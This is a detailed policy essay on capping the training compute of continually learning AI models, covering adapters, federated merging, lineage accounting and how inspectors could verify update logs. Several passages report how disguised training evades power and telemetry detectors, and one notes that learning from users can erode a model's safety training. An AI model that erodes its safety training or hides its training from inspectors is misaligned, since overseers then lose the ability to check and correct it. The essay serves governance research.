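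If compute is recorded as it is used, a company could cross the cap in the middle of an update. Reserving the planned compute before each update would prevent this, and the company would correct the figure afterwards. An update couldn't start if its reservation was larger than the compute left under the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires an estimate of total FLOP before large runs. A system that learns continuously could reserve a day's compute at a time.

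### What happens when a model in service reaches its limit

A developer that reaches the cap before release can stop training, but after release, people may already depend on the model. Little published evidence exists on how the possible responses would affect those people, so the comparison below is mostly inference.

The mildest response is to freeze the model, which means the company stops updating it but keeps it in service. Users lose nothing at first, but the drawbacks grow over time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about software libraries released in March, can't learn a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake however often its users correct it. External memory could fill some of these gaps. Freezing could be more serious for the model that manages computing resources, because its settings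 would gradually become less suitable as prices and workloads changed.

Freezing would also stop repairs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that learning from users can gradually weaken a model's safety training, for example if the model learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate. A company that discovers this only after reaching the cap would need one more update to fix it. A regulator could keep a small reserve for such repairs. One per cent of the cap, or 10²³ FLOP, would cover about a hundred of the updates in the worked case. Because almost any update could be described as a safety fix, the company would have to show what each repair was for and test whether it also made the model more capable.

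Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint. Users would lose recent improvements, and software built around the newer version might stop working properly. A rollback makes sense if the latest updates introduced a dangerous ability or unwanted behavior, but it is a poor way to get back under a limit. Going back one month in the worked case would remove about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the history of the version in service. If the company could then use that compute again, it could train for a month, roll back, and repeat until it got a result it wanted. A rollback therefore shouldn't restore any room under the cap. The company would also have to delete the newer weights or lock them away, or the model the regulator objected to could still be used.

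Withdrawing the model would harm users the most, since they would lose the service and have to find a replacement at short notice. This would be disproportionate if a company accidentally exceeded the cap by one update, or about one ten-thousandth of the cap. Withdrawal is easier to justify if the company deliberately trained far beyond the limit, because leaving the product in service would let it keep the profit. Even then, a regulator could order a return to the last legal version, provided that version was safe.

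With advance permission, a company applies for approval of a further block of updates before it reaches the limit. If a decision took two months, the company in the worked case would have to apply with at least 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP left, more than a quarter of the room it started with. Users would notice a temporary freeze in updates only if the permission came late.

Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would approve a set of small changes a developer could make during a run without asking again. It could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, and grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A regulator could adapt these powers to approve a quarter's updates at once, subject to a compute limit, a fixed training method and agreed tests. This would follow Wilf-Townsend's suggestion that regulators may want to control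 how developers let their models change.

Whether an update counts against the cap could depend partly on how far the model has moved from the version evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on this drift that would automatically trigger a new evaluation when exceeded, but says none of its proposals is fully developed. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. That supports freezing a model when it reaches the cap, then evaluating it before deciding whether to permit more updates.

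If a regulator approves every application to update a popular product because withdrawing or freezing it would upset too many users, the cap will only add paperwork. A second, absolute limit would prevent this. The regulator could, for example, approve updates only up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would give the company in the worked case another fourteen months after it first reached the cap to prepare a replacement.

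## How should updates be added up across many copies?

The accrual rules compared above follow a single series of updates to a single model. Wilf-Townsend points out that if a model learns from each user separately, there will be at least as many models as users, and he suspects that this could finish off regulation aimed at individual models. How serious the problem is for a compute cap depends on what happens to the things each copy learns. A provider could arrange its copies in three ways:

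- All copies share one set of weights. Cursor trains Composer centrally and then installs the new checkpoint everywhere.
- Every user has a separate adapter, and the adapters never mix.
- Copies learn separately for a while, and the provider then merges their learning into a shared model that goes back to everyone.

When copies share weights, each update counts once, because installing a checkpoint involves no training. No law or treaty draft gives a full rule for separate adapters or merged learning, so the rules below are mostly inferred from arithmetic and from the few texts that come close.

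### A hundred million adapters

Suppose 100 million people use an assistant with 32 billion active weights, as many as Kimi K2.5 has. Each person has their own adapter, which the provider trains every day on 10,000 tokens of that person's conversations.

Training an adapter takes about four operations per weight per token, where full training takes six. The forward pass still runs through the whole frozen model, at two operations. The error then has to travel back through the same frozen weights to reach the adapter, at another two. But nobody is going to change the frozen weights, so the computer skips the two operations that would work out how to adjust them. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data, makes the same approximation. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) also adds six operations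 for each of the adapter's own weights. An adapter of the size described earlier has so few weights that this raises the total by less than 1 per cent. For each user, one day of training takes

4 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 1.28 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

That comes to 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a year for one user and 4.7 × 10²⁵ for all 100 million. Both treaty drafts discussed earlier set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. One user's adapter uses about a two-millionth of the cap in a year, while all the adapters together use 47 times the cap.

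These figures assume one training pass over each conversation, but learning facts may take far more. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained each adapter on one Wikipedia article, making about a thousand passes over the article's eight training examples. Each adapter took at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on a model with 8 billion weights, roughly what a user's adapter in the example takes in a year. If the assistant's provider also made a thousand passes, one adapter would use 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year, still only about 1/2,000 of the cap, and the fleet would use 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Whether we count one adapter or all of them therefore matters much more than any detail of the estimate.

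### How separate learning becomes one model

Federated averaging combines the learning of many copies without collecting their data in one place. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, study a Google method called DiLoCo that generalises it. One round goes like this:

1. A server sends the current shared weights to every copy.
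2. Each copy trains on its own data for a set number of steps (30 in most of Google's experiments).
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the ones it received and sends back the difference.
4. The server averages the differences.
5. The server changes the shared weights by that average, sends them out again, and the next round begins.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.0, and three copies train separately and end up at 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6. The weight has changed by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so the server adds the average change of 0.3 and moves the shared weight to 2.3. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so the shared weights keep moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.

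Weight merging can also happen just once, after the copies have finished training. With adapters, the computer multiplies each adapter's two thin grids to get a full-size grid of changes, averages those grids across all the adapters, and compresses the result back into two thin grids. A quicker method combines the thin grids directly. If two adapters have grids *B*₁, *A*₁ and *B*₂, *A*₂, this gives

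½(*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = ½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂) + ½(*B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁)

The first bracket on the right is the average of the two adapters' changes. The other bracket pairs half of one adapter with half of the other, a combination nobody trained.

With either method, merging *N* adapters shrinks each adapter's change to 1/*N* of its size. If a million users all taught the assistant the same thing, the merged model should keep it at nearly full strength, but something only one of them taught it shrinks to a millionth of its original strength.

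Merging takes almost no computation. If each adapter has 100 million weights, averaging a million of them takes about 10¹⁴ additions, less than a tenth of what one user's adapter uses in a day. A cap that covered only the work on the provider's server would therefore exclude nearly all the training behind the merged model.

### Counting by copy, by fleet or by lineage

Suppose the assistant's base model took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is half of the cap and enough to train it on 2.6 trillion tokens. Let *B* be this training compute, *C* the cap, and *U*ᵢ the compute used for user *i*'s updates. Counting per copy requires *B* + *U*ᵢ ≤ *C* for each user. Counting per fleet requires *B* + Σ*U*ᵢ ≤ *C*, summing over all users.

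A lineage rule instead counts whatever went into a particular version of the model. Let *v* stand for a version and for the training or merging step that produced it. Its history *H*(*v*) contains that step and the histories of all the versions it came from, its parents *p*:

*H*(*v*) = {*v*} ∪ ⋃ *H*(*p*)

*T*(*v*) = Σ *c*(*u*), for every step *u* in *H*(*v*)

Here *c*(*u*) is the compute of one step, and *T*(*v*) is the total that has to stay within the cap. Because *H*(*v*) is a set, the base model and every update that fed the version each count only once, however many routes lead back to them.

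Now suppose the provider merges a million of the adapters after a year. Training them took 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP altogether, and adding the base model's 5 × 10²³ brings the merged model's total to 9.7 × 10²³, just under the cap. Adding up the totals of the million copies would count the base model a million times and give 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, half a million times the cap. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the weights in a merge but doesn't explain how to treat a base model that the merged models share.

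Updates that appear in more than one merge should also be counted only once. If a European merge and an American merge each contain 600,000 adapters, and 200,000 of those are in both, the combined total is one million adapters, not 1.2 million. Later rounds of learning add to the total. If the merged model went back to the million users and their copies kept learning at the same rate, the next merge would have to happen within four weeks to stay under the cap.

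The table compares the three ways of counting after one year. In the first row, the provider retrains the shared weights on a billion tokens a day.

| Arrangement | Per copy | Per lineage | Per fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 5.7 × 10²³ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| 100 million separate adapters | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| One million of them merged | 5.0 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
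| All of them merged | 5.0 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

Counting per copy works as long as the adapters are kept separate. Each user's model has had about a millionth more training than the base model and has learned nothing from other users. Once the provider starts merging the adapters, the per-copy figure is far too low. It is the same in the second and last rows, even though every user in the last row has a model whose training used 47 times the permitted compute.

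A fleet total, which adds up the training compute of every copy, includes all training that is later merged, but it also counts training that is never combined in any model. A hundred million people teaching their assistants how they like their emails written would count as one very large training run, and the assistant would reach the cap four days after launch. A product with 1.1 million users would reach it within a year, while the same product with 100,000 users could run for a decade without reaching it. A company could also lower its fleet total by splitting its customers between two subsidiaries.

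The one good argument for the fleet total is that separate adapters can be useful together without being merged. For example, Mind Lab's vote among 198 adapters did much better than a single adapter. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* covers this case because it counts every computation whose result could have changed a given output, including the training of all the networks involved. The count for a vote among 198 adapters would therefore include the training of all 198, while the count for an answer from one adapter would include only its own. A lineage rule could do the same by treating any group of adapters that answers together as a single version.

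*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also discusses something close to a fleet total. It notes that two models from the same base often behave alike, though not always, and that checking each one may be redundant, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families". This makes sense for duties such as safety testing, which a developer can carry out once for the whole family, but it doesn't mean that the family's compute should be added together and counted against a cap. The paper leaves that question open, and mentions only in a footnote that detailed standards will have to cover crowdsourced and federated development.

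The lineage rule seems the best of the three for a cap, because its total rises only when learning accumulates in a model somebody can use. The rule needs to specify whether to count adapters that the provider trains but leaves out of a merge. If the provider tests two million adapters and merges the better half, the rejected million should also count, for the same reason that all eight competing updates should count when only one goes to users. *Keep the Future Human* would exempt trials that people discard on their own judgement. Under a cap, that exemption would let a company lower its compute count by having an employee rather than a program choose which updates to keep.

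### Does merged learning match a single run?

The lineage rule treats a million small updates as equal to one run with the same total compute. Experiments suggest the resulting total is nearly right when copies average their weights often, but far too high when they train separately and merge once at the end.

Charles and colleagues tested frequent averaging by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens, either in the ordinary way or as several copies that averaged their weights every 30 steps. For a model with 10 billion weights, the prediction error was 0.19 per cent lower with two copies than with ordinary training, and 0.29 per cent higher with four. With eight copies of a model with 2.4 billion weights, it was 1.1 per cent higher.

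In the scaling law that Google fitted to ordinary training, error falls in proportion to *N*^−0.0953, where *N* is the number of weights. Compute grows with *N*² because Google trains larger models on proportionally more tokens. An ordinary run with about 6 per cent less compute would therefore have an error 0.29 per cent higher, and one with about 20 per cent less would have an error 1.1 per cent higher, so averaging wastes a little of the compute. The increase in error grew with the number of copies and shrank as the models got larger, but Google tested no more than eight copies.

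Larger groups have since trained models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by participants around the world who were rewarded for the computing power they contributed. By the usual formula, training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as the million adapters in the example. In each round, each participant used at least eight Nvidia B200 chips to train a full copy for 30 steps, then compressed its changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them for averaging. Anyone could join or leave. A program scored the contributions and chose which ones to use, so some of the training never reached the final model.

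Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre with about 1.8 times as much compute. Llama 2 led by 84.3 to 80.6 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely ending to a short passage. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging. It does show that scattered participants can produce a competent model with nearly half the compute allowed under a 10²⁴ cap.

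Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, went further and split the model itself. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, joining and leaving hundreds of times. Each held only one of the model's seven sections, so there were no separate copies and compute can't be counted per copy. The final error came close to that of a centralised run, though the system processed only 63 per cent as many tokens for the same chip capacity. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or some 8 × 10¹⁹ for the average contributor. Scher and colleagues' draft requires advance approval above 10²² FLOP, so the run as a whole would need approval, although each contributor's share is far below the threshold.

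These projects had an advantage that a fleet of personal assistants wouldn't have, because their participants trained on portions of a common body of text, while users talk to their assistants about different things and in different languages. Averaging during training also kept the participants' weights from drifting far apart. Covenant-72B's copies all had the same weights again after every round, while Agora's contributors averaged a small fraction of their weights from time to time.

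Merging works much worse when adapters have trained separately for a long time. Pulici and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged them in groups of up to 32. They tested what an adapter had learned by asking the model to fill in a missing fact without the article. In groups of 16 or more, the merged adapters kept only 12 to 16 per cent of the knowledge the separate adapters had gained, and the margins of error included zero. One adapter trained on all the articles in a group kept 94 per cent. It took 500 training steps, the same number as each single-article adapter, so the merged adapters had used 16 to 32 times as many steps in total.

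When the article was in front of the model, the merges kept much more of the improvement, 87 to 89 per cent, but a randomly chosen adapter trained on a different article kept 82 per cent. Every adapter had learned the same general habit of picking answers out of a text, which survived merging, while facts that only one adapter had learned were mostly lost. Some of the shared improvement may have come from getting used to the format of the questions. The loss of individual facts offers only limited reassurance for a compute cap, because a skill that millions of users all teach a model may matter more than their private facts. The experiment also used one small base model, whose original training had probably included the same articles.

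Merging can fail even when adapters learn the same task. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) reports an experiment with pairs of adapters that differed only in their random starting values. Merging two ordinary adapters cut accuracy to 39 per cent, while a training method designed to make adapters easier to merge kept it at 79 per cent. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026), however, reports that merging eight independently trained adapters raised average accuracy by about two percentage points over a single one. Training the eight jointly raised accuracy further but took eight times as much training compute.

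A regulator could discount merged compute, for example by counting only a fifth of the training behind a one-time merge. But any particular discount would be hard to defend, because results range from almost no loss to almost total loss, and the same training could become more useful once someone finds a better way to combine it. Ordinary runs also get no discount for bad data or clumsy methods. A cap should rest on an upper limit for what a merge could have gained, and counting the compute in full provides one, even if it overstates the gains of companies that merge badly.

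### Copies the developer can't see

So far, the provider has trained the adapters on its own computers and could log every token. Wilf-Townsend asks whether personalised models will stay there or move to users' own computers. Moving them is already technically possible. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that trains adapters on a phone, using the phone's chip for running neural networks.

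A phone would need a smaller model than the one in the example. With 2 billion weights and the same 10,000 tokens a day, one phone would use 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a year, and 100 million phones would use 2.9 × 10²⁴, still almost three times the cap. To save memory, a phone may discard the results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass, which brings the work back up to six operations per weight per token. The European Commission lets providers leave this repeated work out of their count, and a cap could sensibly do the same, since the repetition adds nothing to what the model learns.

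Under a fleet total, the developer would need figures from every phone, including those that are offline or belong to people who don't want to report how much they talk to an assistant. A lineage total needs figures only for the adapters that come back for merging. An adapter that never leaves the phone affects only its owner's copy, so the developer can leave it out of the total. The phone's software could attach a token count to each adapter it sends back. If the count is missing, the developer could assume the most training that the software allows in the time since the last merge. An inspector would still need a way to check the counts.

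With open weights, the developer doesn't control the software either. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that people have shared more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants of a single Llama model, and others presumably keep theirs private. It would be unreasonable to hold Meta responsible for training it can't see or stop. A lineage rule instead holds whoever makes the new version responsible. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a second adds 8 × 10²² and publishes the result, and a third adds 5 × 10²². The third company's version has a total of 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so only that company has broken the cap.

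This works only if each published model comes with a record of its total compute. Casper and colleagues would leave freely available models and data out of the count, partly because such records are often unreliable and partly because anyone can already use those models and data. They would still count anything the same developer released within about the previous six months, and would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Their principles are meant for thresholds that trigger duties, where the exemption is reasonable. Under a cap, however, the third company would count only its own 5 × 10²², and a chain of unconnected companies could take a model as far past the limit as they liked.

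The exemption would also let a company merge adapters that its users had published without counting any of the compute used to train them. At present, the company would gain little from doing so. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* tested methods for weighting published adapters using a small set of examples from a new task. These methods did not consistently outperform a single new adapter trained on the same examples.

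## Can updates to a running model be measured and verified?

The rules for counting updates depend on knowing how much computation each update used. A developer that wants to report this honestly can calculate it from records it mostly keeps already. A party that distrusts the developer, such as a rival government under a treaty, has a harder task because it must also find out whether the developer left out any updates.

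### A meter for honest developers

An update is a job that the developer's software starts on particular chips at a particular time, so the software can open a log entry as each job begins. For the illustrative Composer update, an entry might look like this:

| Log entry | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Job number | 213 |
| Starting checkpoint | Version 159 |
| Tokens trained on | 5 billion |
| Active weights | 32 billion |
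| FLOP from the formula | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chip-hours | 670, on H100s |
| Outcome | Deployed as version 160 |
| Total since release | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

The software has to create each entry when the job starts, or the log would omit the 53 jobs in this example that ended in rejection. Recording the starting checkpoint links each entry to an earlier one, so a missing entry leaves some version without a recorded origin. A developer that trains an adapter for every user would keep the same record for each adapter and add up the compute when it merges them.

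Chip-hours provide a check on the FLOP count, and vice versa. An H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP takes 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 hours on one chip. If longer user sessions made attention multiply the compute by five, the formula would still give 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the job would take more than 3,000 chip-hours.

This check is circular if engineers get the 40 per cent by dividing the formula's FLOP by what the chips could have done at full speed. The chips can supply a separate count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform. These counters also count work that the computer repeats to save memory, so the developer would have to record that work separately if a cap excludes it.

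A log of this kind should have a margin of error far below the 30 per cent the European Commission allows, and developers could start keeping one now. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records provide an outside check. These records already include chip-hours, and Ansari rates them as "currently deployable". He also describes a proposal in which cloud companies would warn customers whose chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold, without looking at their data or code. The billing records would need to separate training from serving, which is simple only if the developer books different chips for each.

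### A small job in a large fleet

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared work. The paper considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones.

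A Composer update is much smaller, at 670 chip-hours, or about 130 H100s running for five hours. The earlier figure of 180 chips assumed that they ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed. If Cursor served its users with 13,000 chips, the update would occupy 1 per cent of them. If training had to finish within one hour to leave time for tests, it would need 670 chips, or 5 per cent of the fleet. Even a year of updates would take only 1.2 million chip-hours, as much as 800 chips use in two months.

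An inspector therefore has to detect tiny jobs that can together exceed a treaty's entire compute cap within a year.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same weights always give the same fingerprint, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint. An inspector could therefore fingerprint the weights in use at random times and compare the results with the developer's log, without seeing the model.

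For a model like Composer, checking fingerprints against the log would show whether every copy runs a declared version. At one update every five hours, the inspector would expect at most 1,752 different fingerprints a year, and any fingerprint missing from the log would reveal an undeclared change. The fingerprints wouldn't show how much compute a change took, because a single small adjustment and a month of training would each produce a new fingerprint. They also wouldn't cover versions that the developer trains but never deploys.

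The inspector has to trust whatever calculates the fingerprint. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using trusted execution environments, protected modes in which a chip runs only code that both sides have approved. These could confirm that the model in service is the one that evaluators tested. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

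### Re-running a sample of updates

An inspector could check how much training produced a new version by repeating that training. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should log their activity for inspectors to check later, and Scher and Thiergart cite him for the idea of re-running part of a developer's declared work. Baker and colleagues develop this into a system in which secure computers re-run samples of the work and compare the results with the developer's claims.

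To check a Composer update, the inspector would need the starting weights, the conversations and their rewards, the training code, and the final weights. The inspector would rerun the code on the same conversations and check whether it produced the same final weights. Two honest runs can differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The comparison would therefore need a tolerance, so comparing fingerprints alone wouldn't be enough.

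The inspector doesn't have to repeat every update. If the developer misreports a share *p* of its updates, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 per cent of updates, about 18 a year, are falsely reported, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Re-running 300 updates would take about 200,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 23 H100s all year. A single false report could easily go undetected, but it would hardly affect the total if the update were of ordinary size.

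Storage is manageable too. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up about 2.1 terabytes, and a year of them takes up 3.6 petabytes. Saving ten checkpoints during each update would let the inspector re-run a tenth of an update at a time. This would cut the compute needed for 300 checks to a tenth but require ten times as much storage.

Finding a place to do this is harder. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run dishonestly. The inspector can also sample only the updates that appear in the log.

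### Looking for updates that aren't in the log

An inspector can search for undeclared work through compute accounting. The inspector adds up the declared work, subtracts it from what the data centre could have done, and checks whether the remaining capacity is enough for a violation. Every operation uses energy, so an outside power meter might seem ideal for this.

However, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage. Suppose the declared work takes up half of a data centre's capacity and honest operations could use anywhere from 1 to 1.2 units of energy each. If an undeclared operation uses 1 unit, the unexplained energy could hide

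0.5 × (1.2 − 1) ÷ 1 = 10 per cent

of the data centre's capacity. Uncertainty about cooling and other overheads would add to that.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because chips run some number formats faster than others.) In the scenario with the most additional information, which included re-runs of the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. If that also held for the 13,000 H100s, the hidden work could include about 14 Composer updates in every five-hour cycle. Power accounting might therefore reveal a large secret training run, but it can't show how many updates took place.

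Instead of measuring how much computation took place, an inspector could try to recognise what kind it was. Training has features that ordinary serving lacks, and three teams published tests of different detectors in 2026:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as serving, which makes it easier to detect.
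- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip. The moment when the chip changes the weights stood out most, because it spends that time mainly moving data through memory and its power briefly drops.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole data centre. In a large training run, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the power rise and fall in a rhythm.

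| Test | Ordinary training | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected | At least 87% detected over a day |

The results are impressive, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly identified 3.06 per cent of other work as training. If 130 chips were training on a declared update and 12,870 were serving, it would flag nearly all of the 130 and about 390 serving chips, so three out of four alarms would be false. An undeclared update of the same size would add about 130 more alarms, which the inspector would have to distinguish from the false ones.

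The inspector could probably reduce false alarms by training the detector on examples of normal serving from that data centre. The detector made no mistakes on new, undisguised jobs when its examples included work on the same types of chip. Updates that run on several chips are also easier to detect, because traffic between the chips provides additional clues. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 per cent of training that ran on several chips, even when they disguised it. However, they tested machines with at most eight chips, and nobody has published a test on a fleet of thousands.

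The meter for the whole data centre would probably miss the update. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the large run used 90 per cent of the available power. The background included several fine-tuning jobs, each using about 1.25 per cent, which the detector treated as normal. A Composer update on 1 per cent of the chips would look like one of these jobs.

Adapter training is also harder to recognise than full training. It changes relatively few weights, so the update that reveals training takes less time. In both studies of individual chips, detection rates were lowest for adapter training that the researchers had disguised. Inspectors would therefore have the most trouble detecting the training method best suited to personalised models.

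Disguising training slows it down or requires more compute, but for updates this may not matter much. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. Increases like these would be a serious obstacle for a company that needed its whole data centre for one run, but a company that doubled the chips it used for a Composer update would still use only 2 per cent of its fleet.

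Each method also depends on equipment that the inspector can trust. An operator who controls the chips could falsify their internal readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-proof counters, which don't exist yet. The inspector's own probes avoid this problem, but the fleet would need 13,000 of them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a method for inspectors who trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The inspector gives the chip small timed problems, and delays suggest that the chip is busy with something else. This could help confirm that a supposedly idle chip is idle, but chips in a serving fleet are busy most of the time.

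Baker and colleagues include methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could begin these without new hardware. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the developer. An automated update process might need only a few people, so few may know about a violation.

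*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two remaining options for governments that trust none of these methods. They could demand full access to everything the chips run, or switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would also end lawful service to users.

### A meter the developer can't alter

A secure counter would suit updates better than a detector because it would measure their size directly. One proposal puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case next to the AI chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such hardware could support claims about how much reinforcement learning a developer has done. Composer's updates are reinforcement learning, so this proposal comes closest to providing a verified update log.

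In another design, small security circuits built into the chip deduct each computation from an allowance. Ansari reports that ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A regulator could give a company enough allowance for a month of updates and renew it after checking the log. The circuits would have to distinguish training from serving, or customers' requests would use up the allowance.

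Estimates vary on how soon such hardware could be ready. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them.

### Chips that can only serve

An inspector has fewer chips to watch if some of them can't be used for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing such chips but consider a limit on data traffic especially promising. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during a joint training run.

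This would make it hard to combine 13,000 chips for one run. But a Composer update needs only about 130 chips, almost exactly the number in one group. The groups would have to be smaller to prevent updates, yet still large enough to hold the model, which fills the memory of 26 H100s at two bytes per weight. A group of 32 chips would have enough computing power for an update every 21 hours, although it might have too little memory to train the entire model.

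Frequent updates create another difficulty because the serving chips need new weights every five hours. Sending 2.1 terabytes in that time requires about 116 megabytes per second. If the fleet's traffic is 500 billion tokens per cycle, a group of 128 chips handles only about 1 megabyte of plain text per second. A bandwidth limit that leaves room only for text would therefore also block the new weights.

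The developer could deliver updates to the running model through a separate channel that the inspector controls. This might make verification easier, since the inspector could fingerprint each new version as it arrived and check that it was in the log. No published design appears to include such a channel. It would suit a model that learns centrally, but not one that learns on the serving chips.

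### Weights that change during a conversation

Fingerprints work for Composer because its weights stay the same between updates. But in a Titans-style model, some weights change as the model reads. If an inspector fingerprints two copies in the middle of different conversations, the results won't match, even if both copies started out identical and the developer has declared everything. The inspector also can't tell from the mismatch whether 300 million memory weights changed as designed or the developer secretly retrained the whole model.

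Researchers don't seem to have published a solution, so the following is inference. The inspector could separately fingerprint the frozen weights, the memory's starting values and the code that changes the memory. All three should stay the same between declared updates. Together with the user's input, they determine how the memory should change, so the inspector could replay a sample of conversations and compare the answers with the originals.

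Verifying updates requires a reliable record of the data that entered and left the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world and fingerprint all the traffic. The inspector would keep the fingerprints, and the company would keep the original data. Later, the inspector could choose fingerprints at random and require the company to produce the data behind them for replay in a secure facility.

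If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Replaying 3,200 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the weights, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ with attention included. The higher figure is about a sixteenth of the compute for one Composer update. Replays could also expose secret retraining of the main weights, because the declared version would give different answers from the ones users received. But replays can differ slightly even when the declared version is the one that ran, so the inspector might miss a small change.

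If the software saves a user's memory, each conversation starts where the last one ended, so the company would have to record a fingerprint of the memory after every conversation. Storage wouldn't be the obstacle, because at 32 bytes per fingerprint, one conversation a day for each of 100 million users would add only about 3 gigabytes a day.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version, but they leave the replay facility and the security of the building to others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to oversee models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none adequate if the operator is a state with extensive resources.

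### Users' conversations as evidence

Checking a developer's training data mostly exposes the developer's secrets before release, but after release it can also expose users' secrets. To re-run one Composer update, an inspector needs five billion tokens from programmers' sessions, which may contain unpublished code, passwords and criticism of colleagues. Three hundred re-runs would need 1.5 trillion tokens.

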